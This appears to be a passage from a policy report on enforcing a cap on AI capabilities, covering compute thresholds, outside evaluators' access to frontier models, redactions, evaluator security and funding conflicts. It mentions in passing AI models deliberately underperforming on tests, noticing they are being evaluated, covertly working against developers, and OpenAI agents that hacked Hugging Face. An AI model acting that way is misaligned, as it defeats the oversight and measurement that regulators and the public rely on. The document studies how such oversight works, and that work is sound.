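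A threshold meant to cover only the most advanced models may therefore have to rise over time. A cap needs a threshold tied to a fixed level of danger, and that threshold has to fall. If a model that can help build a biological weapon is too dangerous today, it will still be too dangerous in two years, when many developers can make a more capable one.

### What recent Claude models used

Outsiders have had to guess how much compute frontier models take because developers keep the figures secret. On December 4, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). These include some models that advanced the frontier, and some used considerably less. The figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to *backslashN's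 Shortform* (2026).

California's threshold therefore doesn't cover most of the year's models from one of the three leading developers. Some of the law's duties apply to the whole company, so Anthropic still has those if any of its models exceeds 10^26 FLOP, but the rules for individual frontier models don't cover its smaller ones. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on backslashN's post, points out that the statement doesn't rule out that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, used more compute. Anthropic hasn't published figures for individual models.

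McCandlish concludes that compute tracks frontier capability less closely than people expect, because many recent gains came from better algorithms. Progress could speed up as AI does more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. Anthropic supported a compute threshold of 10^26 as a starting point in California, but since June it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. Anthropic expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most competitors because it thinks it trains models more efficiently. McCandlish also wants rules to consider a model's capabilities and how much AI accelerates research.

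The problem is worse for international agreements. backslashN notes that the Plan A proposal would publish new algorithms on the assumption that inspectors can watch every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier training takes less compute than people thought, unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and this year's better methods cut that to a third, a secret project would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it. That is a fair point about today's strongest models, but the table above shows that it would not hold for long at sixfold gains a year.

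### The case for counting compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute thresholds as a first filter to identify potentially risky models for notification and closer study. Evaluations and risk assessments then help regulators decide what the developer has to do. Supporters of compute thresholds don't usually claim that the thresholds measure danger, and the paper also advises regulators to update them and combine them with other measures.

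Training compute works well as a legal threshold because a company knows the figure before training and an inspector can check it during the run. Two inspectors who agree on the accounting rules should reach similar figures, whereas UK AISI and CAISI can get different scores when testing the same model. Training compute doesn't include the extra computation a model can use when performing tasks, which made a large difference in UK AISI's tests.

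A regulator can also lower the threshold as algorithms improve. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to 1.7 × 10^24 after one year to represent the same capability. The EU allows at most six months for objections to a change, which is manageable because efficiency would improve by a factor of about 2.4 in that time. California's lawmakers would have to amend the law. Both jurisdictions would have to rely on the same imprecise estimates of efficiency gains.

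A lower threshold covers more developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects to a federal bill drafted by Anthropic with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that he thinks the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and harm startups. He puts the leading models at around 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

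Anthropic's statement came four days later and weakens the second argument, since most of this year's Claude models used less than a tenth of that amount. The first argument is stronger, and Kumar and Manning's forecast supports it. However, they made the forecast in April 2025 from outside estimates of compute, and Anthropic says such estimates have been too high for its own models.

A revenue test like California's would protect small companies from most of the burden of a low threshold. That makes sense for a transparency law, because the state loses little if a startup publishes no safety report. A cap couldn't exempt small companies, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous if its developer has no revenue. The regulator would have to inspect every developer above a threshold that keeps falling, and test many harmless models to find the few dangerous ones.

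## Access to frontier models

Companies decide how much access outsiders get to models that a regulator might want to test. A customer sees only a released model's answers. Someone working inside the company may also see stronger, unannounced models and their training records.

### From public use to a desk inside the company

Public access to a model is enough to calculate its ECI score or time horizon, but the results come late, because a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it. At Anthropic's recent pace of about 29 AECI points a year, a three-month delay leaves the public roughly 7 points behind.

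Testers who get a model before its release can shorten the delay. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions since GPT-4. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that assessors of o3 had received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. METR's *Updates* list pre-release evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, also compared Sol with earlier checkpoints of the same model (*Scheming research*). Epoch AI sometimes gets a model shortly before launch to run its benchmarks. The UK and US institutes get early access to models under voluntary agreements with developers.

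This is too late for a ban on training, and possibly for a waiting period, since the company's own researchers may have used the model for weeks by then.

Testers learn more when they can read a model's raw reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem. Developers often hide this text from customers or show them only a summary. In 2025, OpenAI let METR read GPT-5's reasoning, and METR noticed that the model was somewhat aware of being evaluated, which it might not have learned from scores alone. Under a cap, testers could also use raw reasoning to catch a model that gives wrong answers on purpose, as long as people can still follow what it writes.

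Safety training creates a different problem, because a model that refuses to write an attack may score badly on a hacking test it could easily pass. Testers who want to know its full ability need a version without the usual safeguards, and developers have given such versions to METR and the two institutes.

Internal models and data show how far a company has got. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. Documents can be as useful as models. To check one Anthropic risk report, METR read a version with five passages that the public never saw, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and replies to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

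An embedded evaluator works inside the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that this lets evaluators watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about it and talk directly to employees.

| Access | What it lets an outsider measure | Who had it in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public use | Ability of released models | Everyone, including Epoch AI, academic groups and the AI Futures Project |
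| Early use | The same, before launch | METR, Apollo Research, UK AISI, CAISI, sometimes Epoch AI |
| Raw reasoning | Cheating, and awareness of being tested | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce |
| Fewer safeguards | Abilities that refusals hide | METR, UK AISI and CAISI, for some models |
| Internal models and data | The company's actual frontier and its pace | Mainly METR |
| Embedded staff | Causes of progress, and how the company makes decisions | METR at Anthropic; four organizations at OpenAI, on narrower terms |

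An embedded evaluator doesn't automatically get all the access listed higher in the table. Transluce's staff, for example, will work in OpenAI's offices but see less internal data than METR has seen at Anthropic.

### METR's place inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. The team has six members, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). METR will publish its risk assessments, and Anthropic can't veto them, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic compares the team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, although Anthropic, unlike a bank, can ask the team to leave.

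Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals and some, such as figures on compute and training, is commercially sensitive. The evaluators see this material and tell the public what they conclude from it.

Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture and with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks. It is talking to several other organizations, including Hugging Face. It presents the Accenture partnership as part of the same plan to embed evaluators, but said in September that many details were still undecided. It also admitted that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

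### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-level access. The agreements in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, are narrower:

| Evaluator | What it will study | Time and access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months; selected models, checkpoints and training records | Two public reports |
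| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Public findings |
| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | Six weeks from early December; a few models, at least one of them internal | Public report, with nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Researchers who analyze the model's internal workings | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

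OpenAI can ask all four to redact confidential information or delay publication. Apollo has the clearest published protection against abuse of this right. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential to the project.

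Conversations with employees are a weak point because Apollo can't publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say that it refused. If an engineer mentioned that AI now runs most of the training experiments, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence before publishing that, and records of who ran an experiment may not show who had the idea.

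Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on every request for more access, but Transluce will publish the requests and OpenAI's answers. If the two disagree, Transluce can take the matter to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee will also receive the complete, unredacted report, so at least one body above OpenAI's management will see the evidence, although that body belongs to the same organization.

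Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements don't meet Altman's pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work for OpenAI. Both criticisms seem fair, although OpenAI intends to give Transluce broader access for a second assessment in early 2027.

For a capability cap, what these agreements cover matters more than how generous they are. All four cover alignment and safeguards, meaning whether models behave as intended and what happens if they don't. None commissions a measurement of how capable OpenAI's internal models are or how fast they are improving. Transluce will test at least one internal model, but the public will learn nothing about it. OpenAI has no counterpart to METR's assessment of Anthropic's pace, so a regulator couldn't compare the two companies.

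### What redaction costs

METR's assessment of AI R&D acceleration at Anthropic, which found that progress had roughly doubled in speed, shows how much a company can withhold even from a report it can't veto. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and to say whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material, and it did both. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR considered most informative, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The table was difficult to write because describing some of the redactions clearly would have revealed what they were meant to hide.

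METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to put it together. If the evidence had been clear, the redactions would have mattered little, since any competent and honest evaluator would have reached the same conclusion. Because it was ambiguous, readers have to rely on METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

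Six weeks earlier, Cotra (2026) had argued against this in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She wrote that outsiders must generally trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but shouldn't have to trust its judgment on hard scientific questions. Published evidence lets independent scientists reach their own conclusions and lets competitors copy safety methods that work. It also exposes evaluators who are incompetent or too friendly to the company.

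Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This is a serious reason, because an explanation of why a company's models are improving so quickly may well include its best training methods, and publishing those would speed up the race that a pace limit is supposed to slow. But the same information is valuable to Anthropic's business, so readers can't tell how much Anthropic redacted for safety and how much for profit. METR has seen the evidence and could judge, but its terms let it report the effect of a redaction, not its contents.

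Other METR projects lost much less:

- Sato, answering for METR in a forum discussion, listed the redactions from its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5. They included some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI. None affected METR's conclusions.
- In the Frontier Risk Report, METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, the four companies had redacted nothing else important to its conclusions.
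- After METR's August investigation of the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, Cotra thought a careful reader could interpret the incident about as well as she could.

These reports mainly covered what models can do or what they did. The acceleration assessment examined how a company improves its models, which is close to its most valuable secret. The measurement needed to limit the pace of AI progress is therefore likely to be the most heavily redacted.

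One response would be to ask evaluators narrower questions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that companies make specific safety claims for evaluators to test. Cotra considers this premature because companies' current claims are too vague to check and don't cover all the important questions. She would rather have evaluators investigate freely and produce new evidence.

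A cap would allow a more precise claim, such as "No model in use at this company scores above 170." An evaluator can publish a yes or no on that claim without revealing how the company trained its models. A yes or no works less well for the pace of progress. Anthropic's own threshold depends partly on whether AI caused the acceleration, and showing that requires an explanation others can examine.

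A regulator could avoid some of the drawbacks by receiving the unredacted report and asking a second evaluator to check it. The company already knows the evidence, so it could contest the result in a closed court hearing. Its competitors would still have to trust that the regulator had applied the rule equally to everyone.

### Too little time

Early access can be too short for evaluators to find out what a model can do. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR said in 2025 that it had relatively little time to test o3 and o4-mini and expected better results with more elicitation. Under a cap, a company near the limit would benefit from a rushed test, because it could understate what the company's model can do.

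The US framework allows at most 30 days of access before release. That is enough for a basic evaluation such as METR's time horizon, but probably not for a study of how much a model helps amateurs in a laboratory. METR's assessment at Anthropic took eleven weeks.

More testing days just before release wouldn't solve everything. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage inside a company long before its release, and it may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do embedded work. But UK AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview support the general point that the choice of checkpoint matters, since one checkpoint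 failed to complete a simulated attack that a later one completed.

Even embedded evaluators can have little time and a narrow scope. METR spent only six days on site at OpenAI for its Hugging Face investigation. The investigation mostly covered a single week in July and left out earlier episodes during training, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

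### The evaluator as a target

An organization with access to several companies' unreleased models is attractive to thieves. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had targeted it twice in the spring.

In March a METR researcher put a tool for managing AI agents on a personal server. A flaw in the tool's code silently switched off the login requirement, leaving the tool open to the internet for several days. An attacker asked one of the agents for its API key, the credential that lets software use a company's models, and got it. Over three weeks, the attacker used credits worth about $600,000. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations normally use very large numbers of tokens and the models' developer had provided the credits free, with no spending limit. The key gave access only to public models.

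The second episode came closer to what developers fear. In May, attackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models used AI agents to search METR's systems for weaknesses. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database tool with a bug that could have revealed unpublished results. The database also contained some outputs from sensitive models, which had been put there by mistake. The attackers probed the tool in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug. An independent security researcher reported it. METR shut down nearly all its public services and suspended its staff's access to sensitive data while it investigated.

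METR believes nobody stole sensitive information. It has since hired a security lead, separated its public services from its internal systems and added alerts for unusual use of API keys. These are sensible fixes, but a developer deciding whether to share its training methods now has a concrete reason to hesitate. If a law required every company to give several evaluators access, each evaluator would be another possible source of leaks.

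Working on the developer's premises reduces this risk. OpenAI will provide the devices and infrastructure for Transluce's staff, so less data has to leave the building. But the evaluators then depend on equipment that OpenAI controls, and the company might be able to see what they are looking for. This matters little in a friendly pilot but would matter a great deal if the evaluators were enforcing a limit.

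Confidentiality also restricts what evaluators can say. METR (2026) refers to each unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers involved see its answers. Staff may use only public information when they comment on AI companies. METR warns them that they can reveal something even by confirming a lack of access, or by betting on public prediction markets about matters on which they may have inside information. These rules limit what some of the people who know most about unreleased models can contribute to public forecasts.

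### Chinese models

Western evaluators have little or no early access to Chinese models. Every company in the Frontier Risk Report was American, as are the five developers METR lists as past partners in risk assessment. CAISI evaluated models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai after the developers had released them.

After release, these models can be easier to study than American ones. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without a company's permission, remove its safety training, or train it further to bring out hidden abilities, and the developer can't revoke their access. But access to released models doesn't let outsiders test any stronger models that a Chinese company may be using internally, and those matter most under an international limit. An American company might reasonably refuse to slow down if inspectors could examine its unreleased models but not those of its Chinese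 competitors.

### Permission and legal right

Most of the access described above exists because a company agreed to it. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. It could choose not to invite METR again. OpenAI's agreements with Apollo and Transluce both run out within months, and OpenAI could decline to renew them. Companies also pledged to work with outside evaluators in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but the pledge is not legally binding.

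Evaluators who depend on companies for future access have a reason to soften their criticism. So far, METR hasn't visibly done so. In May 2026, it said that the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support the report's conclusion, and that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on that evidence alone. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR deeper access than before. That is encouraging, but METR had agreed that the risk from the model was very low. Nobody has yet seen how a company treats an evaluator whose findings would stop it from training or using its best model.

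The EU AI Office doesn't have to wait for a company to offer access, because the AI Act lets the Commission request access to a model through an API or other technical means, including source code, and fine a company that refuses. METR already gives the office technical help. When the office considered the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient, it could follow up with formal requests. In the same position, Transluce could appeal to OpenAI's executives and the board's safety committee and publicize OpenAI's refusal, but it couldn't itself force OpenAI to hand anything over.

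Legal access also has weaknesses. A company that fears a fine will send its lawyers to meet the inspectors, and engineers may talk less freely than they did in METR's fifteen or so interviews at Anthropic. The office must also know what to ask for, which is difficult from outside. METR received the private version of the August risk report along with a lot of other internal data, which is how it learned that Anthropic's private estimate of its speedup was less definite than the public one.

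The legal right to access is also least certain for models that companies use only for their own research, which are the ones outsiders most need to examine. Companies may argue that the Act exempts these models. Anthropic has voluntarily shown some to METR, but the Commission might have to win a court case before it could see them.

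## Who pays for the measuring

An evaluator with full access to a company's models still has to pay its staff, rent computers and hire the experts whose work it times. The money comes from donors, governments and AI companies, all of which have some interest in the results.

### Epoch AI's donors and customers

In its review of 2025, Epoch AI (2026) reported that it had 21 full-time staff, raised $10.3 million and spent $5 million. In October 2026 the foundation Coefficient Giving gave it $22.7 million. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every donation of $70,000 or more. It shows that Coefficient Giving has given $47.8 million since June 2022, about 96% of the total value of donations with stated amounts. No other donor with a stated amount has given as much as $1 million.

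Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. The foundation also uses research it funds. Luke Muehlhauser, who runs its AI governance grants, told Epoch AI that Epoch's reports often supply numbers for the foundation's estimates of when powerful AI will arrive, and that those estimates guide its grants.

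Epoch also sells research. These are some of the customers it lists:

| Customer | Work |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | The FrontierMath benchmark (2024–25); an audit of its data and a verifier for a new set of open problems (2026) |
| Google DeepMind | The paper behind the ECI (2024–25); tests of its models (2025); a test of its AI mathematician (2026) |
| xAI | Tests of its models (2025) |
| Anthropic | A small pilot for a new benchmark (2024) |
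| EU AI Office | Technical consultations (2026) |
| METR | A software engineering benchmark (2025) |
| Bridgewater and Sequoia, two investment firms | Consultations (2025–26); research on reinforcement learning (2025) |

The list may omit jobs worth less than $30,000 and gives no prices. Epoch AI says that when it chooses customers, it considers whether it will have full editorial independence over anything publishable. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that donors don't subsidize companies.

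Four of the companies whose models Epoch ranks have been its customers. There is no sign that their payments have raised their scores. OpenAI paid for two projects in 2026, and in November Epoch rated OpenAI's best model well below Anthropic's at office work. One unflattering result proves little, but an evaluator that favored its customers would avoid publishing it.

Epoch also invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, as part of a diversified portfolio. It reasons that if AI advances very quickly, the stocks should rise and give it more money just when its work matters most, since it would have more to measure and have to compete harder for staff. This is sensible for a research group, but it would be hard to defend if Epoch's index became the official scale for a cap, because a high score could then stop a product and move share prices. Anthropic says an independent evaluator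 shouldn't hold equity in the company it evaluates, and Epoch doesn't name the stocks it holds.

### METR's donations and free tokens

METR depends on donations and says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding program run by TED. Its other donors include Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, people from the trading firm Jane Street, and UK AISI. METR names more than a dozen donors but gives no amounts, so outsiders can't calculate how much it depends on any one of them, though they can for Epoch.

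The tax filing on ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* page shows METR took in $13.6 million in 2024 and spent $8.2 million, about half of it on salaries. Contributions made up 99.7% of its revenue and it earned nothing from services, which supports its statement about payment. METR has grown since then, so its current budget is probably larger. It now has a small contract with the EU AI Office to help assess the risk of losing control of AI.

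One drawback of METR's independence is that it has to raise more money elsewhere. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, explains in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained their models. To judge these arguments, METR needs people who might otherwise work for those companies, and it has to compete with the companies' pay. The highest salary in METR's 2024 filing was about $244,000.

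METR used to be open to donations from AI company employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts stayed below half of its funding. Now it can't accept donations made or directed by anyone who works at a frontier AI company, according to METR's *Why donate?*.

METR does accept free use of models, which developers provide for its general research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Free tokens for testing a company's own model give METR the access it needs to inspect that model, but free tokens for other work are closer to a gift, because METR would otherwise have to buy them. The tokens stolen from METR this spring were worth about $600,000. Coefficient Giving gave Epoch $600,000 for compute in July, so a donor could in principle pay for METR's tokens as well, though the bill might be large because the longest tasks require so many tokens.

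### Public money and the scale of the industry

The government bodies began with very different resources. In 2023 the British government put £100 million into the taskforce that became UK AISI. The American spending law for 2024 provided up to $10 million for the institute that became CAISI. The European Commission announced in May 2024 that the AI Office would employ more than 140 people, but many work on promoting AI or on other parts of the AI Act. These are founding figures, and governments have since revised their plans.

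Some public money goes to the nonprofits. UK AISI donates to METR, the EU AI Office hires both METR and Epoch, and the British science department has consulted Epoch. These arrangements give governments expertise they would struggle to recruit. They also make a government's test a less independent check on METR's work, because METR may have helped design the method.

All these sums are tiny beside what developers spend. Epoch AI notes that AI companies are building individual data centers that cost tens of billions of dollars. $10 billion would fund Epoch at its 2025 level of spending for 2,000 years. Measuring AI doesn't have to cost nearly as much as building it, but a company that disputes a result can afford far more lawyers and statisticians than the evaluator.

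### How OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath became public

Epoch AI announced its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, when the previous best was 2.0%. A new version of the benchmark's paper appeared the same day, with a line thanking OpenAI for its support.

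A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to that line in January. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, the post said the more than 60 mathematicians who helped write the problems didn't know about OpenAI's role. Most had believed that only Epoch would use their work. Meyer (2025) soon covered the story for *Fortune* in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*.

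Epoch AI then published the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 whose solutions Epoch would keep to itself. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share them with anyone else.

Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before OpenAI presented o3. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the contributing mathematicians. The contract only partly explains why they weren't told, because it allowed Epoch to say that an AI company was sponsoring the work, and many of them didn't hear even that.

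None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. The Decoder reported that Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's score was accurate but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the 50 held-back problems. That test could detect crude cheating but not a modest advantage, because a model that solves 13 of 50 problems could have a true success rate on similar problems of anywhere from about 16% to 40%.

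Epoch changed several things afterward:

- It promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly.
- It now publishes its list of donors and customers.
- For the harder set of 50 problems that it delivered later in 2025, also for OpenAI, it held back 20. That is 40% of the set, compared with 17% of the first one.
- It found other funders for some of the work. Coefficient Giving paid for improvements to the benchmark, and Schmidt Sciences paid for a pilot of a successor built from unsolved problems.

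These are improvements, but OpenAI still owns the original problems and remains a customer. Disclosure lets readers discount a score they distrust. It wouldn't be enough under a cap, because one company would own part of the test a regulator used to judge its rivals.

### The dispute over METR and Anthropic

In September, Amodei called for evaluators inside every frontier company, giving METR as an example and comparing the arrangement to bank supervision. Within days, Gyges (2026) responded in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not be one.

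Gyges begins with personal relationships, quoting METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research center, Constellation, which hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside, and Gyges thinks many METR staff would fail that test. METR's funding rules can't solve this problem because it doesn't involve money. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. Barnes has gone further in one respect by selling all her OpenAI equity to avoid a conflict with METR's work. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly. The review would be cheap, and readers would learn much more from it than from a general statement about social ties.

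The second objection is that METR is small, with about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands. An examiner doesn't have to watch everything a bank does, and a small team can learn a lot from the right documents. METR estimated Anthropic's pace with the equivalent of two and a half people. But Anthropic now hosts six METR staff. If five companies each hosted six, METR would have about five people left for everything else, including its time horizon work.

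Gyges also objects that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. METR has never claimed the powers of a regulator. In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said that it had not meant to claim "to be providing meaningful oversight or accountability", and that its top priority was developing the science of evaluation. METR and Gyges largely agree on this point, and the exaggeration is in the comparison with bank supervisors. METR's role at Anthropic has since grown well beyond the informal pilots described in that statement, so it would help if METR said plainly which powers it still lacks.

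### Donors with a stake in Anthropic

Gyges's most complicated objection is that METR's money comes indirectly from people with a stake in Anthropic. The main funders of Coefficient Giving invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving also funded the research center from which METR separated. By Gyges's account, Coefficient Giving had also funded a program at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and that program recently gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but admits that this can't be proved. METR's public list mentions neither Coefficient Giving nor RAND, though it ends by thanking "many others".

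Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's 2021 funding round, and Moskovitz and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt took part, according to the company's announcement. The announcement doesn't show what any of them owns today. Tallinn and the charities of the other two appear on Epoch's list of donors. METR thanks Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes much of Tallinn's giving. METR bans donations from people who work for AI companies, but not from people who own shares in them.

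Such donors could push an evaluator either way. As shareholders they would gain from reassuring findings, but many give because they fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, and alarming findings would support that view. No one has produced evidence that a donor changed a METR result, and METR has publicly contradicted Anthropic on whether the company's research has doubled in speed. In court, though, a company wouldn't need to show which way the bias ran. It could argue that the donors dislike AI, and a competitor could argue that the same donors favor Anthropic.

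Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, extends the criticism to the whole field. He focuses on the AI Evaluator Forum, twelve organizations that published a letter calling for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. He argues that many of them grew with funding from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good, and that the same people keep reappearing across organizations. For example, Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs an organization called Guidelight, co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute and has worked for OpenAI and for Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds support METR.

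Epoch and METR also have people in common. In January 2026 Cotra, who works at METR, was one of four members of Epoch's board. Jean-Stanislas Denain helped develop the method behind the ECI and now works at METR. Some overlap is unavoidable because most people who understand frontier models have worked at AI companies or at the few groups that study them. The ECI and the time horizon also come from mostly different tests, so personal ties between staff can't make their results agree. The bigger danger is that people with the same background and donors will overlook the same questions.

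### What each source of money makes harder

An organization funded by philanthropy depends on the decisions and fortunes of a few people. Epoch could lose nearly all its large donations if one foundation changed its priorities. Philanthropic donations may also come to depend more on the AI industry's success. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI complete their planned stock market listings. Stan points out that scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on their valuations. A strict cap could lower those valuations and so reduce the donations that pay for measuring whether companies obey it. METR's ban on gifts from company employees protects it only partly, because an employee can give to a foundation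 that independently chooses to fund METR.

Contracts are more dependable as long as the customer is satisfied. Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be fairly paid, as they are in established industries. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it but admits that pooled or government funding would be better. Under a cap, a company that chose its own evaluator could pick the one that put the least effort into elicitation.

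Public money can free an evaluator from depending on donors or customers, but governments' priorities change. The American government has already removed the word "safety" from its institute's name. A government may also want its own country's companies to win, which would make its measurements less credible to other countries.

A compulsory levy would keep companies from choosing who tests them, unless they also divided the money among evaluators, which would make them customers again. If a ministry divided it, evaluators' budgets would again depend on politics. If developers had combined revenue of $30 billion, a 0.1% levy would raise $30 million a year, more than twice the combined spending of Epoch in 2025 and METR in 2024.

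## The work that no organization has taken on

Extra money would pay for more tests, but several jobs that a cap depends on have no organization fully responsible for them. One reason is that nobody has yet needed the precision a legal limit would require.

### How precise a cap would have to be

OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, scores 136.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI gives it a 90% interval of 132.97 to 138.02, which is 5.05 points wide. The frontier rises by 14 points a year, so this width corresponds to:

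5.05 / 14 = 0.36 years, or about 4.3 months of progress

If every new frontier model had an interval this wide, the upper end would reach a legal limit about 4.3 months before the lower end passed it, and in between a regulator could not tell whether the best models had crossed the limit. The period is longer for newer models. Claude Fable 5, the highest-scoring model in Epoch's September data, has an interval of 159.33 to 165.76, which is 6.43 points, or about 5.5 months.

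A limit of 160 points would have left seven models in doubt in September because their intervals included 160. All seven were released between March and July, and four scored above 160 while three scored below. No model on Epoch's list had an interval entirely above 160, so a regulator who had to prove a violation with that level of confidence could not have acted against any model on the list.

A legislature can choose who bears this uncertainty by assigning the burden of proof. If the regulator has to prove a violation, a model like Fable 5 could exceed the limit by about 3 points, or nearly three months of progress, without penalty. A company that has to prove compliance must keep its models about 3 points below the limit.

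CAISI's general scale looks much more precise. CAISI gives GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260, plus or minus 28. It gives DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 and considers that model similar to GPT-5, which OpenAI released about eight and a half months before GPT-5.5. The frontier therefore rose by roughly 54 points a month, and GPT-5.5's interval covers only about one month of progress. But DeepSeek's model was two months behind the frontier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose and eight months behind on the ones CAISI chose. That six-month difference is worth more than 300 points, far more than the stated error, which reflects little of the uncertainty from the choice of tests.

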